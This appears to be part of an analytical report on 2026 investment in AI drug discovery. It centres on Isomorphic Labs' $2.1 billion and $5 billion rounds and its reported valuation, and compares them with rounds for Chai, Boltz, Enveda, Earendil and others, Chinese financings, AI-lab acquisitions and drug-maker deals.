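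These falls are probably smaller than they look, because young companies often work in secret and announce their first rounds long afterward. BioCentury's *Seed and series A money up in 1H25* first put early funding for the first half of 2025 at $4.7 billion and warned that the total might climb well above $5 billion. A 15% fall to $4.4 billion implies that the 2025 figure was later revised to about $5.2 billion. The fall between the two first counts is only 6%.

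J.P. Morgan's figures for 2025 changed even more. At the start of 2026, the bank reported that seed and Series A rounds had fallen from 228 in 2024 to 191 in 2025, and the money raised from $10.6 billion to $8.7 billion, according to BioSpace's *Early-Stage Biotechs Feel the Squeeze as Funding Favors Derisked Assets* (2026). By July, the bank had revised its 2025 figures up to 242 rounds and $11.1 billion, both higher than its figures for 2024.

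The same thing could happen to the figures for 2026. Fierce Biotech's *Early-stage funding slumps toward post-pandemic low, piling more pressure on biotech startups* (2026) reported J.P. Morgan's first count for the first quarter as 50 early rounds worth $2.3 billion, against 60 rounds worth $3.7 billion a year earlier. By the end of June the bank had counted 114 early rounds worth $4.8 billion, slightly behind the pace of 2025 in number and about 14% behind in value. Early funding did not share in the recovery, but how far it fell is still uncertain.

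Round names also obscure how far a company's drugs have advanced. Beeline Medicines raised $426 million as a Series A, although its leading drug was already in Phase 2. If J.P. Morgan had included Isomorphic's Series B, the share of money going to Series B and later rounds would have risen from 71% to 74%. Investors would have looked more cautious, even though the additional money went to a company with no drug in trials.

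Isomorphic probably didn't take money away from new companies, since few of its investors were obvious sources of seed money for biotech. Ashwin Singhania of Ernst & Young told BioPharma Dive that seed funding and funding for first-time founders were scarcer than five years earlier, and he worried that cuts to American basic research would reduce the supply of new ideas. BioPharma Dive also reported that many investors were backing start-ups that had bought a ready-made drug from China. A fund that can back a drug close to human trials has less reason to pay for years of laboratory work.

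To that extent, the first-half figures support Zercher's view that technology money was going to Isomorphic without depriving the rest of biotech of funding. It is harder to say whether this split is healthy, because technology investors showed little sign of helping the companies that were shortest of money. If Isomorphic's drugs failed, the harm could also spread beyond its investors, since failures at a few well-known AI companies could make biotech funds demand even more of the others.

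Isomorphic's round looks like an exception, though a less isolated one than the "DeepMind halo" suggests. Fierce Biotech was right that big money was available for AI drug development, since six other AI companies raised more than $200 million each. But all the other megarounds in BioCentury's count, with and without AI, averaged about $310 million, about a seventh of what Isomorphic raised. Galen Growth made the larger claim that investors had come to believe in AI as a new way to industrialize drug discovery. If so, ordinary AI companies should have found money more easily than other biotechs, but in the first half of 2026 the typical AI company raised less.

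## 2026: where else the money for AI drug discovery went

AI drug companies raised more large rounds in the second half of 2026. Stock market investors, AI laboratories and drug makers also put money into the field. Some paid for drugs already in trials, and others for software that might help other organizations find drugs.

### Private rounds

Cure (2026), which tracks health-care financings, lists 36 rounds of $10 million or more for AI drug discovery between January and October. The table shows eight of the year's rounds, using figures from Cure and other reports.

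| Company | Month | Amount, $ million | Valuation, $ billion | Lead investor | Most advanced drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earendil Labs | March | 787 | not disclosed | none named | ready for Phase 2 |
| NewLimit | June | 435 | 3.1 | Founders Fund | first trial planned for 2027 |
| Chai Discovery | July | 400 | 3.8 | Index Ventures | none announced |
| Enveda | September | 311 | about 2 | Catalio Capital Management | Phase 2 |
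| Anew Labs | September | 290 | 1.5 | HSG, IDG Capital and Hillhouse | none reported in trials |
| Pathos AI | October | 237 | about 3 | Bristol Myers Squibb | nearing the trials needed for approval |
| Warp Sciences | October | 215 | 0.9 | Lightspeed | none; sells chemistry services |
| Boltz | November | 110 | not disclosed | Bessemer Venture Partners | none; sells models |

Earendil uses machine learning throughout the development of antibodies and similar drugs. Its most advanced drug blocks TL1A, a protein that promotes inflammation. According to BioSpace's *Backed by Sanofi, Pfizer, Earendil Bags $787M for AI-Driven Biologics Design*, the company has more than 40 programs but keeps much of its technology secret. Earendil raised the $787 million over more than one round. 1stOncology's *Earendil Labs Announces $787 Million in Financing to Scale AI-Driven Biologics Discovery* (2026) reproduces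 the company's press release, which refers to "financing rounds" without giving their number or dates. Each round may have been smaller than NewLimit's or Chai's.

Enveda looks for drugs in nature instead of designing them from scratch. A plant extract can contain thousands of molecules, most of which nobody has identified. A mass spectrometer breaks the molecules into fragments and measures them, and Enveda's model, PRISM, predicts each molecule's structure from the measurements. Chemists then check the predictions and turn the most promising molecules into drugs, as Move the Needle's *Enveda’s AI search for new medicines hidden in nature* (2026) explains. Enveda's founder, Viswa Colluru, used to work at Recursion.

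Enveda has three drugs in human testing and is evaluating 17 programs, according to *Enveda, an AI drugmaker, banks $311M in venture funding* (Wu, 2026). Its valuation doubled after early results from two of the drugs. In one study, nine adults took a pill for eczema for 28 days, and by day 42 their severity scores had fallen by an average of 85%. Most AI drug companies had less to show than this, but it is weak evidence that the drug works, because the study had no placebo group and eczema often improves by itself for a while.

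Pathos uses AI mainly on drugs that already exist. Its software, Foundry, combines clinical, genetic and commercial data to choose which drugs to develop and identify which patients are likely to respond. Most failures in drug development occur at this stage, and better molecular design may do little to prevent them. Pathos has four cancer drugs in clinical development. Bristol Myers Squibb led the investment in Pathos and became a customer the same day, with three years' exclusive use of Foundry for its neuroscience programs. A customer can judge the product better than most investors can, but it may also accept a high share price to secure the software.

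NewLimit's first drug is RNA packed in tiny fat particles. The RNA carries the instructions for transcription factors, proteins that turn genes on and off, according to pharmaphorum's *NewLimit raises $435m for liver trials, and other financings*. NewLimit wants to make old liver cells behave like young ones, and designs its treatments with an AI model called Ambrosia. It originally expected to take more than a decade to reach human trials, but now plans to start them six years after its founding. Quartz (2026) reported that NewLimit's valuation more than tripled in twelve months. Cure leaves the company off its list, presumably because it regards NewLimit as an aging-research company that uses AI rather than an AI company.

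Chai and Boltz sell drug makers the use of their models. Chai's customers choose a spot on a target protein, and the model designs antibodies to attach there. In the company's own study, 16% of the antibodies from its Chai-2 model attached to the chosen spot, according to Fierce Biotech's *Chai brews up $400M series C to fuel AI molecule models*. At that rate, a laboratory can find several that work by testing a few dozen designs, instead of screening enormous numbers of antibodies as usual. Chai signed deals with Lilly, Pfizer and Novartis in 2026, and its valuation nearly tripled in seven months. It planned to spend the $400 million from its Series C on data, computing and engineers, according to its law firm, Fenwick.

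Boltz began by giving its models away, and researchers downloaded them more than five million times. The company raised a $28 million seed round in January. Its co-founder Gabriele Corso said in February that a much better open model would come soon, but the models Boltz released in June, one for small molecules and one for proteins, were proprietary. Customers pay by the "molecular token", a unit of the information the models process. Nexithon Technologies' *Boltz raises $110M Series A as molecular token usage jumps 50x* (2026) reports that the small-molecule model found working starting points for six of ten difficult targets, after Boltz tested 28 to 51 compounds for each.

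Six of the 20 largest drug makers now pay for Boltz's platform. The fiftyfold growth in token use is less informative, because Boltz measures it from June, when it had just begun to charge, and does not disclose its revenue. Bessemer says that confirming a starting point for a drug can now cost as little as $10,000, compared with hundreds of thousands of dollars by older methods. That saving is small next to the roughly $12 million it costs to take one candidate through preclinical testing.

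Tech.eu's *London-based Boltz raises $110M Series A* (2026) reports that Boltz has 40 AI researchers at its office in King's Cross, the part of London where DeepMind has its headquarters. Boltz and Isomorphic are therefore competing for staff as well as customers, but their business models are very different. Jaderberg said in November that Isomorphic was not selling tokens or access to its models. Isomorphic hopes to earn much more from each drug but will have to wait years for the money, while Boltz gets paid whether or not its customers' drugs succeed.

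Warp Sciences, founded by Kevin Weil, who previously led OpenAI's science group, plans to use robots and AI to make and test variations of drug molecules. Drug makers have long sent this work to contractors such as the Chinese company WuXi AppTec. If AI models propose far more molecules, the laboratories that make and test them may become the bottleneck, and Warp's investors would profit whichever model was best.

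Chai, NewLimit and Pathos all had higher valuations than Recursion, whose shares were worth about $1.9 billion in November. Recursion has several drugs in trials, while Chai had none and was valued at twice as much. Private investors may have been right that newer models are much better. But a private valuation reflects only the views of the keenest buyers, while Recursion's share price also reflects the views of investors who think it is too expensive, since they can sell their shares any day.

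Some platform companies acquired a drug by merging with another company. In November, Valo Health and Montai Therapeutics, both created by the venture firm Flagship Pioneering, agreed to merge. Valo contributed AI models of human disease, and Montai contributed a Phase 1 drug for ulcerative colitis.

### Stock market listings

Insilico Medicine, which uses AI both to choose targets and to design molecules, listed in Hong Kong on December 30, 2025. According to Dogum's *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, it raised about $293 million and was the first AI-driven biotech on the exchange's main board. Lilly and the Chinese technology company Tencent had agreed in advance to buy some of the shares. Unlike Exscientia and Recursion when they listed in 2021, Insilico already had Phase 2 results for a drug it had found with AI.

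Generate:Biomedicines, a protein design company that works with Novartis, raised $425 million in its Nasdaq listing in early 2026. It was the largest biotech listing since 2024 and raised about as much as Recursion had in 2021.

Generate did not keep that position for long. Kailera, an obesity drug company, raised $625 million in the spring, and Parabilis's record listing followed a little over a month later. BioSpace counted 18 biotech listings in the first half of the year, compared with eight in all of 2025. AI drug companies could evidently list again, but so could other biotechs. Kailera raised almost 50% more than Generate without presenting itself as an AI company. The AI companies probably benefited from general demand for biotech shares.

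### China

Chinese AI drug companies announced 57 financings worth nearly 15.8 billion yuan (about $2.3 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to *AI制药史上最大融资来了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. That was more than three times the total for 2025, and more than the previous three years combined. The number of companies funded rose only from 38 to 44.

Earendil, Anew Labs, 元思生肽 ($150 million) and 寻明生科 ($100 million) together raised almost 9 billion yuan, nearly 60% of the total. The recovery appears somewhat broader than 虎嗅网 concludes. It says the extra money went to a few leaders, but by its own figures the other Chinese companies raised nearly 7 billion yuan in nine months. That is at least a quarter more than the whole Chinese sector raised in 2025, which was at most about 5.3 billion yuan.

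The Chinese total also depends on which companies count as Chinese. Earendil, whose $787 million makes up about a third of it, has its headquarters in Beijing but its legal home in Delaware. Many of its investors are foreign, including Sanofi and DST Global. 虎嗅网 treats it as the overseas arm of a Chinese company, 华深智药. Cure and other Western trackers include the $787 million in their worldwide totals, so adding the Chinese total to theirs would count it twice.

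MoleculeMind, a Chinese company that designs proteins with AI, has raised more than $100 million in total, according to 财经网's *AI蛋白质设计平台公司分子之心获逾亿美元融资* (2026). The headline doesn't say that the figure is cumulative, which can make it look like the size of a single round.

Anew Labs is the closest Chinese counterpart to Isomorphic. It grew out of a research team that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, set up in 2021, the year Alphabet founded Isomorphic. It has its own models for predicting structures and designing molecules and antibodies, and ByteDance kept 56% of the shares after the first outside round. Anew has publicly presented one of its drugs, an inhibitor of the inflammatory protein IL-17, whereas Isomorphic had presented none as of May. Anew raised $290 million in that round, less than half of what Isomorphic raised in its first outside round.

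Like Isomorphic, Anew had a large technology parent and a strong set of models. These helped it raise far more than a typical AI drug company, but far less than $2.1 billion. Part of the gap may reflect Isomorphic's better science and the fame of AlphaFold. Another part may be unrelated to either company's merits, since American investors have become wary of Chinese technology and Anew's named investors are mostly Chinese.

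### Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies that make general-purpose AI models also began buying biotechs in 2026. Dogum lists two purchases by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In April it bought Coefficient Bio, an AI biotech that had been working in secret, reportedly for about $400 million in stock. In October it disclosed that it had bought Mithril Medicine, a muscular dystrophy company with one employee. Mithril's programs became Anthropic's first in-house drug projects.

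OpenAI announced in October that it was buying Orchestra Bio, on undisclosed terms, to develop AI agents that connect scientific findings with decisions about studies and drug development. It had also invested in Chai, and invested again in the July round. Anthropic's venture fund invested in Basecamp Research, a London company that raised $140 million in September to develop AI models that design long stretches of DNA for treating cells inside the body. Anthropic also works with Enveda.

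An AI laboratory that buys a small biotech gets experienced scientists and real projects on which to test its models. Unlike an investor in a drug company, it may recover the cost through better products for drug makers even if none of the drugs succeeds. The $400 million that Anthropic paid for Coefficient is therefore weak evidence of what Coefficient's drug research alone was worth. Anthropic also paid in its own shares, so the price depended partly on Anthropic's valuation.

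The most immediate threat to Isomorphic is probably competition for researchers who understand both machine learning and chemistry. The AI laboratories want them too, for their life-science teams. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, in the largest stock market listing on record, and can now offer recruits shares that they will eventually be able to sell on an exchange. Isomorphic's employees have to wait for a listing or a buyer.

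The scientific competition is less direct so far. A general-purpose model can read papers, plan experiments and write code, but drug designers still need specialist models to predict binding. Buying Orchestra brings OpenAI closer to the business of Pathos, which also helps drug makers choose what to develop. General-purpose agents could still help Isomorphic's rivals. An agent cannot run IsoDDE, but it can run specialist models from Boltz or Chai as tools, which gives a small company some of the design process that Isomorphic built for itself.

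Mithril was a tiny purchase but could be the more interesting one. If one person with AI can bring a drug close to human trials, the early stages of drug discovery will become cheaper for everyone, and Isomorphic's large staff and computing budget will be less of an advantage. Mithril is not yet proof of that, because its drugs still have to go through the same trials as any others. Dogum, who edits a magazine on drug discovery, doubts that AI will cure most diseases within ten years, because too much about biology is still unknown.

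### Drug makers

Drug makers have more experience than venture investors in judging molecules, so their spending is a useful check on investors' enthusiasm. The 20 largest drug makers signed AI deals with a headline value of $29.5 billion in 2025, according to McKinsey figures quoted by Nexithon Technologies. They paid about 2% of this upfront, or roughly $600 million. Between 60% and 90% of the value depended on later success in trials or sales.

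McKinsey estimated investment in AI drug discovery for the same year at $8.4 billion, about 14 times the upfront payments. The figures are not entirely comparable, since smaller drug makers also sign deals and partners often pay for research as it proceeds. Even so, the companies that would use the drugs were risking far less cash at the start than investors were.

Companies offering specific molecules got better terms than average. In April 2025, Sanofi paid Earendil $125 million upfront for two antibodies for autoimmune and bowel diseases. BioWorld put the deal's total value at up to $1.8 billion, including another $50 million due soon after, so the upfront share was about 7%. In January 2026, Sanofi agreed to as much as $160 million in upfront and near-term payments for access to several programs from Earendil's AI platform, about 6% of a possible $2.7 billion. By March 2026, Sanofi was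 also an investor in Earendil.

Lilly paid Insilico $115 million upfront, roughly 4% of a deal worth up to about $2.75 billion, according to 虎嗅网. That payment was larger than the $82.5 million that Isomorphic had received from Lilly and Novartis together in 2024. Insilico's June collaboration with the Korean company SK Biopharmaceuticals could be worth over $2.5 billion, but Dogum gives no upfront figure, so its value to Insilico is hard to judge. The same is true of Merck's March deal with Infinimmune, an antibody company that could receive up to $838 million.

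Sanofi's repeated payments are probably the best sign of a satisfied customer in this group, because Sanofi had nine months to study Earendil's antibodies before it signed the second deal. Its stake in Earendil is harder to interpret, because Sanofi may have bought it partly to stay close to a supplier and learn early about its new drugs. Other drug makers also bought shares in AI companies during the year. Lilly invested in NewLimit and in Superluminal, which designs obesity drugs, and Takeda helped lead a small round for the protein designer Accipiter.

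### Isomorphic's share and the breadth of the boom

The 36 rounds on Cure's list add up to about $5.6 billion, and Isomorphic's May round makes up 38% of that. The list leaves out NewLimit and 元思生肽 and stops at the end of October. The total rises to about $11.3 billion with those two companies, Isomorphic's $5 billion in November, Boltz's $110 million and a $25 million round for PsiThera, which designs pills for immune diseases. Isomorphic raised $7.1 billion of the larger total, or 63%, and the other companies raised about $4.2 billion in 39 rounds.

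A broader definition of an AI company lowers that share a little. BioCentury counted six AI companies besides Isomorphic that raised more than $200 million in the first half of the year, but only Earendil and NewLimit appear in this total. If the other four raised about $310 million each, the average for the other large biotech rounds, Isomorphic's share falls to 57%. In November, the data company Dealroom put the 2026 total for all drug discovery start-ups at $23.2 billion, according to CNBC figures that Nexithon Technologies cites. Isomorphic would account for about 31% of that.

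The rest of the field still appears to have grown. New Market Pitch's *All the fundraising deals in the AI in drug discovery market* lists 29 deals for 2025, worth $2.1 billion. Excluding Isomorphic's first outside round and Insilico's listing leaves $1.3 billion, less than a third of the $4.2 billion that other companies raised in 2026. New Market Pitch and Cure select companies differently, but their totals for the first quarter of 2026, the only quarter both cover, are within 3% of each other ($965 million and $989 million). But McKinsey's figure for 2025 is about four times New Market Pitch's, so the threefold growth may partly reflect rounds that New Market Pitch missed.

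Other companies also raised money faster after Isomorphic's May round. On Cure's list, they completed 12 rounds before it and 23 between then and the end of October. Only one of the 12, Earendil's, was for $100 million or more, compared with seven of the 23. Isomorphic's success may have encouraged other investors, but stock market listings revived at the same time, which could also explain the increase. Cure may also have missed more of the earlier rounds, because it first published its list in July.

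Isomorphic's investors supplied only part of this money. Thrive also backed NewLimit and Chai. Three of the firms that joined Isomorphic in November had already invested in related companies: Greenoaks in NewLimit, Sequoia in Chai, and Andreessen Horowitz in Boltz and the antibody company BigHat. Rounds that included any of these four firms total about $1.0 billion of the $4.2 billion. Other investors, including drug makers, Chinese funds and specialist health-care firms, also funded AI drug discovery.

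Eleven rounds of $100 million or more still made up 76% of the $4.2 billion. The median round was $48 million, but that figure overstates what a typical AI drug company could raise, because Cure excludes rounds below $10 million.

The year's rounds do not yet show money moving to companies with drugs in human trials, although Eluri (2026), in *Milestone Monday*, reports that investors say it is and that they no longer back just any company with an AI label. At least eight of the companies other than Isomorphic had taken a drug into human trials, and they raised about 38% of the $4.2 billion. Their share was about the same from September to November as earlier in the year. In the wider biotech market, companies with drugs in human trials received about two-thirds of the venture rounds in the first half of the year.

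The AI companies with the most advanced drugs did not raise the most either. MindRank, which has an AI-designed obesity and diabetes pill in Phase 3 in China, raised $52 million in July. Drug Farm raised $55 million the same month as it prepared a Phase 3 trial of an AI-developed drug for a rare genetic disease. Chai, which had announced no drug of its own, raised almost four times as much as the two combined. Investors may have had good commercial reasons to put less into MindRank and Drug Farm, since MindRank faces many competitors and the disease Drug Farm is targeting first affects few people.

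## November 2026: the $5 billion Series C

On November 17, 2026, Isomorphic Labs announced that it had raised another $5 billion, six months after its $2.1 billion round. The Series C was the largest private financing in biotech history, exceeding the $3 billion that Altos Labs started with in 2022. Isomorphic had still not tested a drug in people. In July, MindRank had raised about a hundredth as much, though its AI-designed pill was already in Phase 3.

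### The investors and the plans for the money

Two American investment firms, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, led the round. Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley venture firm, invested for the first time, as did several investors that Isomorphic did not name. Alphabet and all six other earlier investors (Thrive Capital, GV, CapitalG, MGX, Temasek and the UK Sovereign AI Fund) invested again. Isomorphic called the round oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than it accepted.

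Every earlier investor returned, which is a good sign because they had presumably followed the company's work since May. But investors also buy into new rounds to keep their share of a company from shrinking, and even a small purchase counts as taking part.

The company's three announced rounds total $7.7 billion. An undisclosed part of this came from Alphabet, although Eluri describes the total as money from outside investors. Isomorphic now accounts for most of the year's venture funding for British biotech, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026). At May's exchange rate, the new round was worth about £3.7 billion, three and a half times what all other British biotechs had raised in the first half of the year.

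In May Isomorphic planned to spend its money on IsoDDE, its drug programs and hiring. In November it added research into how diseases work, and said it was assembling a group of partners for this. This is the most interesting change, because the IsoDDE benchmarks did not measure whether a target drives a disease. Isomorphic also wants to build an organization that can run clinical trials, and "global infrastructure" for AI-led bioengineering, which could mean laboratories, data centers or both. As in May, it did not say how much would go to each use.

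Demis Hassabis told Bloomberg that the company had more than 20 programs under way, compared with the 17 Buntz reported in May. He also wanted to move beyond small molecules into "pretty much all modalities", meaning kinds of drug (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*). He would not give a new date for the first human trial.

Isomorphic almost certainly had enough cash. Even at ten times its estimated 2024 rate of loss, the money it raised in May would have lasted about two years. The new $5 billion would pay for nearly ten approved drugs at Sertkaya and colleagues' average cost per drug, or fewer than two at Deloitte's. Isomorphic may have raised it so early because investors were eager. A company that expects to need money for Phase 3 trials may prefer to sell shares before its first trial results, which could disappoint.

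### The reported valuation

Isomorphic declined to disclose its valuation, according to a Reuters report cited in MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). The published figures come from Bloomberg's anonymous sources. *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round* (Dina, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's reports. In October, Isomorphic was in early talks about a round valuing it at $40 billion or more, perhaps as much as $50 billion. On November 4, Bloomberg put the figure at about $50 billion, but its sources warned that the deal had not closed and that the details could change.

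After the announcement, pharmaphorum gave an "estimated" value of $50 billion without naming a source, and it may have been repeating Bloomberg's figure. None of these accounts specifies whether the $50 billion is a pre-money or post-money valuation, so the investors bought either an eleventh of the company (if pre-money) or a tenth (if post-money).

Alphabet remains in control even if it bought none of the new shares. It held at least 75% of the company in August, and selling a tenth of the company to others would still have left it with at least 67.5%.

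### How many drugs would justify $50 billion

A simple calculation gives a sense of the price. Suppose an approved drug is worth $10 billion on the day of its approval. To be worth that much, it would have to earn a profit of about $1.6 billion a year for ten years, so this is a very successful drug. Suppose also that 10% of drugs entering trials succeed, that approval is ten years away, and that investors want a return of 10% a year. The value of one program today is then

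$10 billion × 0.10 ÷ 1.10¹⁰ ≈ $0.39 billion.

At that value, a company would need about 130 programs to be worth $50 billion, or 65 if its drugs succeeded twice as often. In both cases, about 13 drugs would reach the market, more than a quarter of the 46 novel drugs the FDA approved in 2025. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Value of one program today | Programs needed for $50 billion | Value of 20 programs |
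|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion drug, 10% succeed, ten years | $0.39 billion | 130 | $7.7 billion |
| 20% succeed | $0.77 billion | 65 | $15.4 billion |
| Approval in eight years | $0.47 billion | 107 | $9.3 billion |
| 20% succeed and approval in eight years | $0.93 billion | 54 | $18.7 billion |
| $5 billion drug | $0.19 billion | 259 | $3.9 billion |

Doubling a drug program's success rate doubles its value, while saving two years raises its value by about a fifth. Isomorphic's public claims are mostly about speed, but its valuation depends more on whether its drugs work.

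The 10% success rate applies to drugs that enter trials, and none of Isomorphic's had. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that about 68% of candidates get through preclinical testing. Allowing for this lowers the value of a program to $0.26 billion and raises the number needed to about 190.

The calculation also ignores the cost of developing the drugs. Thirteen approved drugs would cost about $6.7 billion at Sertkaya and colleagues' average, which includes the cost of failed drugs, and about $35 billion at Deloitte's. Isomorphic has already raised enough to cover the lower figure, but the higher one would use up most of the $50 billion.

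Other omitted factors favor the company. If the valuation includes the new $5 billion in cash, the programs have to be worth only $45 billion, which takes about 117 of them. Isomorphic also receives upfront payments from its partners and may receive milestone payments and royalties. Partnered programs are worth less to it than the table implies, because the partner keeps most of the profit, but the partner also pays for most of the trials. Finally, Isomorphic could sell the technology. Max Jaderberg, its president, has ruled out selling access to the models for now, but a large drug maker might pay a great deal for IsoDDE even if Isomorphic's first drugs failed.

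### The investors' case

Greenoaks and Sequoia have not published any such calculation or presented Isomorphic as a collection of 20 drugs. Neil Mehta, the founder of Greenoaks, described drug discovery in the announcement as "an optimization challenge of almost infinite scale". He believes deep learning can predict complex biological behavior accurately enough to make the search for medicines systematic. Konstantine Buhler, a partner at Sequoia, called the company's work "foundational technology for the future of medicine" and pointed to its growing portfolio of drug candidates. Hassabis told Bloomberg that he was trying to build a platform "to do hundreds of drugs a year".

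On this view the current programs are only the first batch, and most of the value lies in later ones. Suppose Isomorphic starts the same number of new programs every year, indefinitely, and each is worth $0.39 billion on the day it starts. At a 10% discount rate, a sum received every year forever is worth ten times the yearly amount, so each additional program per year adds about $3.9 billion to the company's value today. The existing 20 programs are worth $7.7 billion, so the other $42 billion would require 11 new programs a year.

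That is much less daunting than 130. A company that went from 17 programs to more than 20 in six months might reach it fairly soon, even with ordinary success rates. If the engine also doubled those rates, the existing programs plus five new ones a year would be enough. This is probably the best argument for the price, and it explains why investors might accept it without knowing much about any single drug.

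But it requires Isomorphic's advantage to last. Later drugs have to be as valuable as the first, although Isomorphic will presumably start with the best targets it can find. If Boltz, Chai or another company can soon design equally good molecules, several companies will pursue the same targets and each drug will earn less. The assumption of $10 billion per drug also fails long before Isomorphic reaches hundreds of drugs a year. If Hassabis meant approved drugs, hundreds a year would be several times the industry's present output, and health systems could hardly pay $1.6 billion a year in profit on each.

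The evidence for the engine was still preclinical. On November 2, at a Bloomberg conference in London, Jaderberg said that Isomorphic was in its "first innings" but also that "Our hypothesis has been proven", Dina reports. Laboratory and animal data could support a claim that the engine designs good molecules, but they can't prove that those molecules help patients, which the $50 billion depends on. In September, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) had made the objection more generally, writing that "Rhetoric is no substitute for results" in *AI is not yet driving drug development*.

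### Comparison with Recursion

Recursion, which acquired Exscientia in 2024 and has several drugs in human trials, had a market value of about $1.9 billion in November. Isomorphic's reported valuation was about 26 times as high, and the $5 billion it raised was more than twice Recursion's market value.

By the calculation above, $1.9 billion is the value of about five programs, so stock market investors seem to value Recursion for its handful of drugs and add little or nothing for its ability to find more. Investors may be even more pessimistic than that, since drugs already in trials should be worth more than $0.39 billion each if they are anywhere near as promising as the calculation assumes. Isomorphic's 20 programs, by contrast, would account for only about 15% of $50 billion, and nearly all the rest is the expected value of drugs it has yet to start.

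Both prices could be reasonable if Isomorphic's models are much better than the ones Recursion and Exscientia used to build their drugs. The published benchmarks give this some support, but they compare IsoDDE with AlphaFold 3 and other structure models, not with Recursion's original method of studying images of cells. Recursion has also dropped several programs after seeing data, which brings down a share price, whereas Isomorphic has never had to report a trial result.

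The usual differences between a private valuation and a stock market price could explain some premium, but a factor of 26 must mostly reflect different expectations.

Isomorphic's reported valuation is also about 15 times Exscientia's at its 2021 listing, after which Exscientia lost four-fifths of its value. Isomorphic's later investors therefore have far more to lose if the market loses confidence again. The company itself is better protected than Exscientia was, because it has billions of dollars in cash and does not need to sell shares in a bad year.

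### A large round in a falling market

The round closed while AI companies' shares were falling. *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (Jensen, 2026) attributes the fall to the downfall of Nvidia's chief executive, who was gone for less than two weeks, and to elections that showed how angry voters were about data centers. Investors also doubted that spending on AI would pay off, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026).

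Jensen concludes that Isomorphic's investors seemed unfazed, and the dates partly support this. Bloomberg's sources said on November 4 that the deal was still open, so the investors could have withdrawn over the next two weeks but did not. However, they could have negotiated a lower valuation. The figure of about $50 billion dates from the day before the steepest fall, and Isomorphic has not confirmed it since. If the company had raised the same amount at a $40 billion valuation, outsiders would not have known.

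The fall had little connection with Isomorphic's business. The company's eventual income depends on drug sales and partners, and sick people will need medicines whether or not data centers earn a good return. The most direct link is computing power, but Hassabis told Bloomberg that the company had "very secure compute pipelines", which is credible because Alphabet designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centers. A long slump would do more harm through Isomorphic's investors. Technology investors have funded most of its growth, and those who lose heavily on other AI companies may have less to put into the next round.

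Anthropic completed the largest stock market listing on record two days after Isomorphic's announcement. Investors were evidently still willing to buy into a few leading AI companies, so the Series C is weak evidence about the market for AI drug companies in particular.

### What the round adds to the May debate

In May, commentators disagreed about whether money was available for AI drug development in general or only for Isomorphic. The $5 billion Series C strengthens the case that Isomorphic is an exception, since it exceeded the $4.2 billion that other AI drug companies had raised in 39 rounds during the year. HedgeCo Insights' *Isomorphic Labs Raised $5 Billion in a Series C* (2026) also describes very large rounds as going increasingly to a small set of AI companies with strategic backers and plenty of cash.

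In May, Thrive was the only private investor outside the Alphabet group, so the price rested heavily on one firm's judgment. That is less of a concern now that Greenoaks, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz have reached a similar view. They had some basis for comparison because each had already invested in a related company.

Their judgments are not fully independent, because venture firms watch one another closely and a famous lead investor attracts others. All three are best known for technology investments, and no specialist biotech fund is among the named investors in either 2026 round. The Series C therefore fits the split between technology and biotech money that Ben Zercher of PitchBook described in May.

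Eluri reports that investors say they no longer fund a company just for its AI label, and that money is moving to companies with drugs in trials. The first claim agrees with most of the year's evidence. In September, Eluri writes, AI companies accounted for five of the year's ten largest biopharma venture rounds, but BioCentury had found that the median AI company raised less than the median company without AI in the first half of the year. Investors were selective about AI companies but put large sums into the ones they chose.

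The second claim is harder to reconcile with a record round for a company whose work is all preclinical. By the count given earlier, AI drug companies, including Isomorphic, raised about $11.3 billion in 2026, and only about a seventh of that went to companies known to have a drug in human trials. The claim may well be true of biotech specialists, who are perhaps the investors Eluri describes, but it was not true of the funding as a whole.

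Small companies gained little from this. In July, *Biotech startup funding gap widens despite rebound in VC investment* (Wu, 2026) reported that people in the industry feared small start-ups were being left behind. The Series C may hurt start-ups that design drugs with AI, since Isomorphic can now outbid them for researchers and computing power. It could also help a few of them if investors who missed the oversubscribed round look to invest in the next best companies.

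### The collaboration with Merck

On November 19 Isomorphic and Merck & Co., the American drug maker known as MSD outside the United States and Canada, announced a research collaboration to look for small molecules against a single cancer target, which they did not name. Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) gives the terms. Isomorphic designs the molecules with IsoDDE, using data from Merck. Merck handles preclinical and clinical development, manufacturing and sales. Isomorphic receives an upfront payment, milestone payments if the work succeeds, and royalties that vary with sales.

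Merck is the fourth large drug maker to hire Isomorphic, after Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. The deal covers one target, which is a small commitment for a company of Merck's size, though Merck considers the target strategically important. As with the Johnson & Johnson deal, the companies did not disclose the upfront payment. The announcement adds little to the evidence from the Series C, because the investors very likely knew about the deal before they bought their shares.

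Merck's data could matter well beyond this target. Scientists outside Isomorphic had wondered since February how much of IsoDDE's performance came from private data, and large drug makers hold decades of unpublished measurements, including those of many molecules that failed. Merck evidently thinks its data will improve the designs. The published terms do not show whether Isomorphic may use what its models learn from Merck's data in other programs. If it may, each new partner's data would make IsoDDE better and harder to copy.

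Isomorphic also has an option to pay part of the development costs in return for higher royalties. Small biotechs can rarely afford this because Phase 3 trials are expensive. With the Series C, Isomorphic can keep a larger share of a partnered drug's profits while Merck provides the experience of running trials, but it would also lose more if the drug failed. Its decision will be a useful sign of its confidence in the molecule, particularly if it has to decide before the first results in patients.

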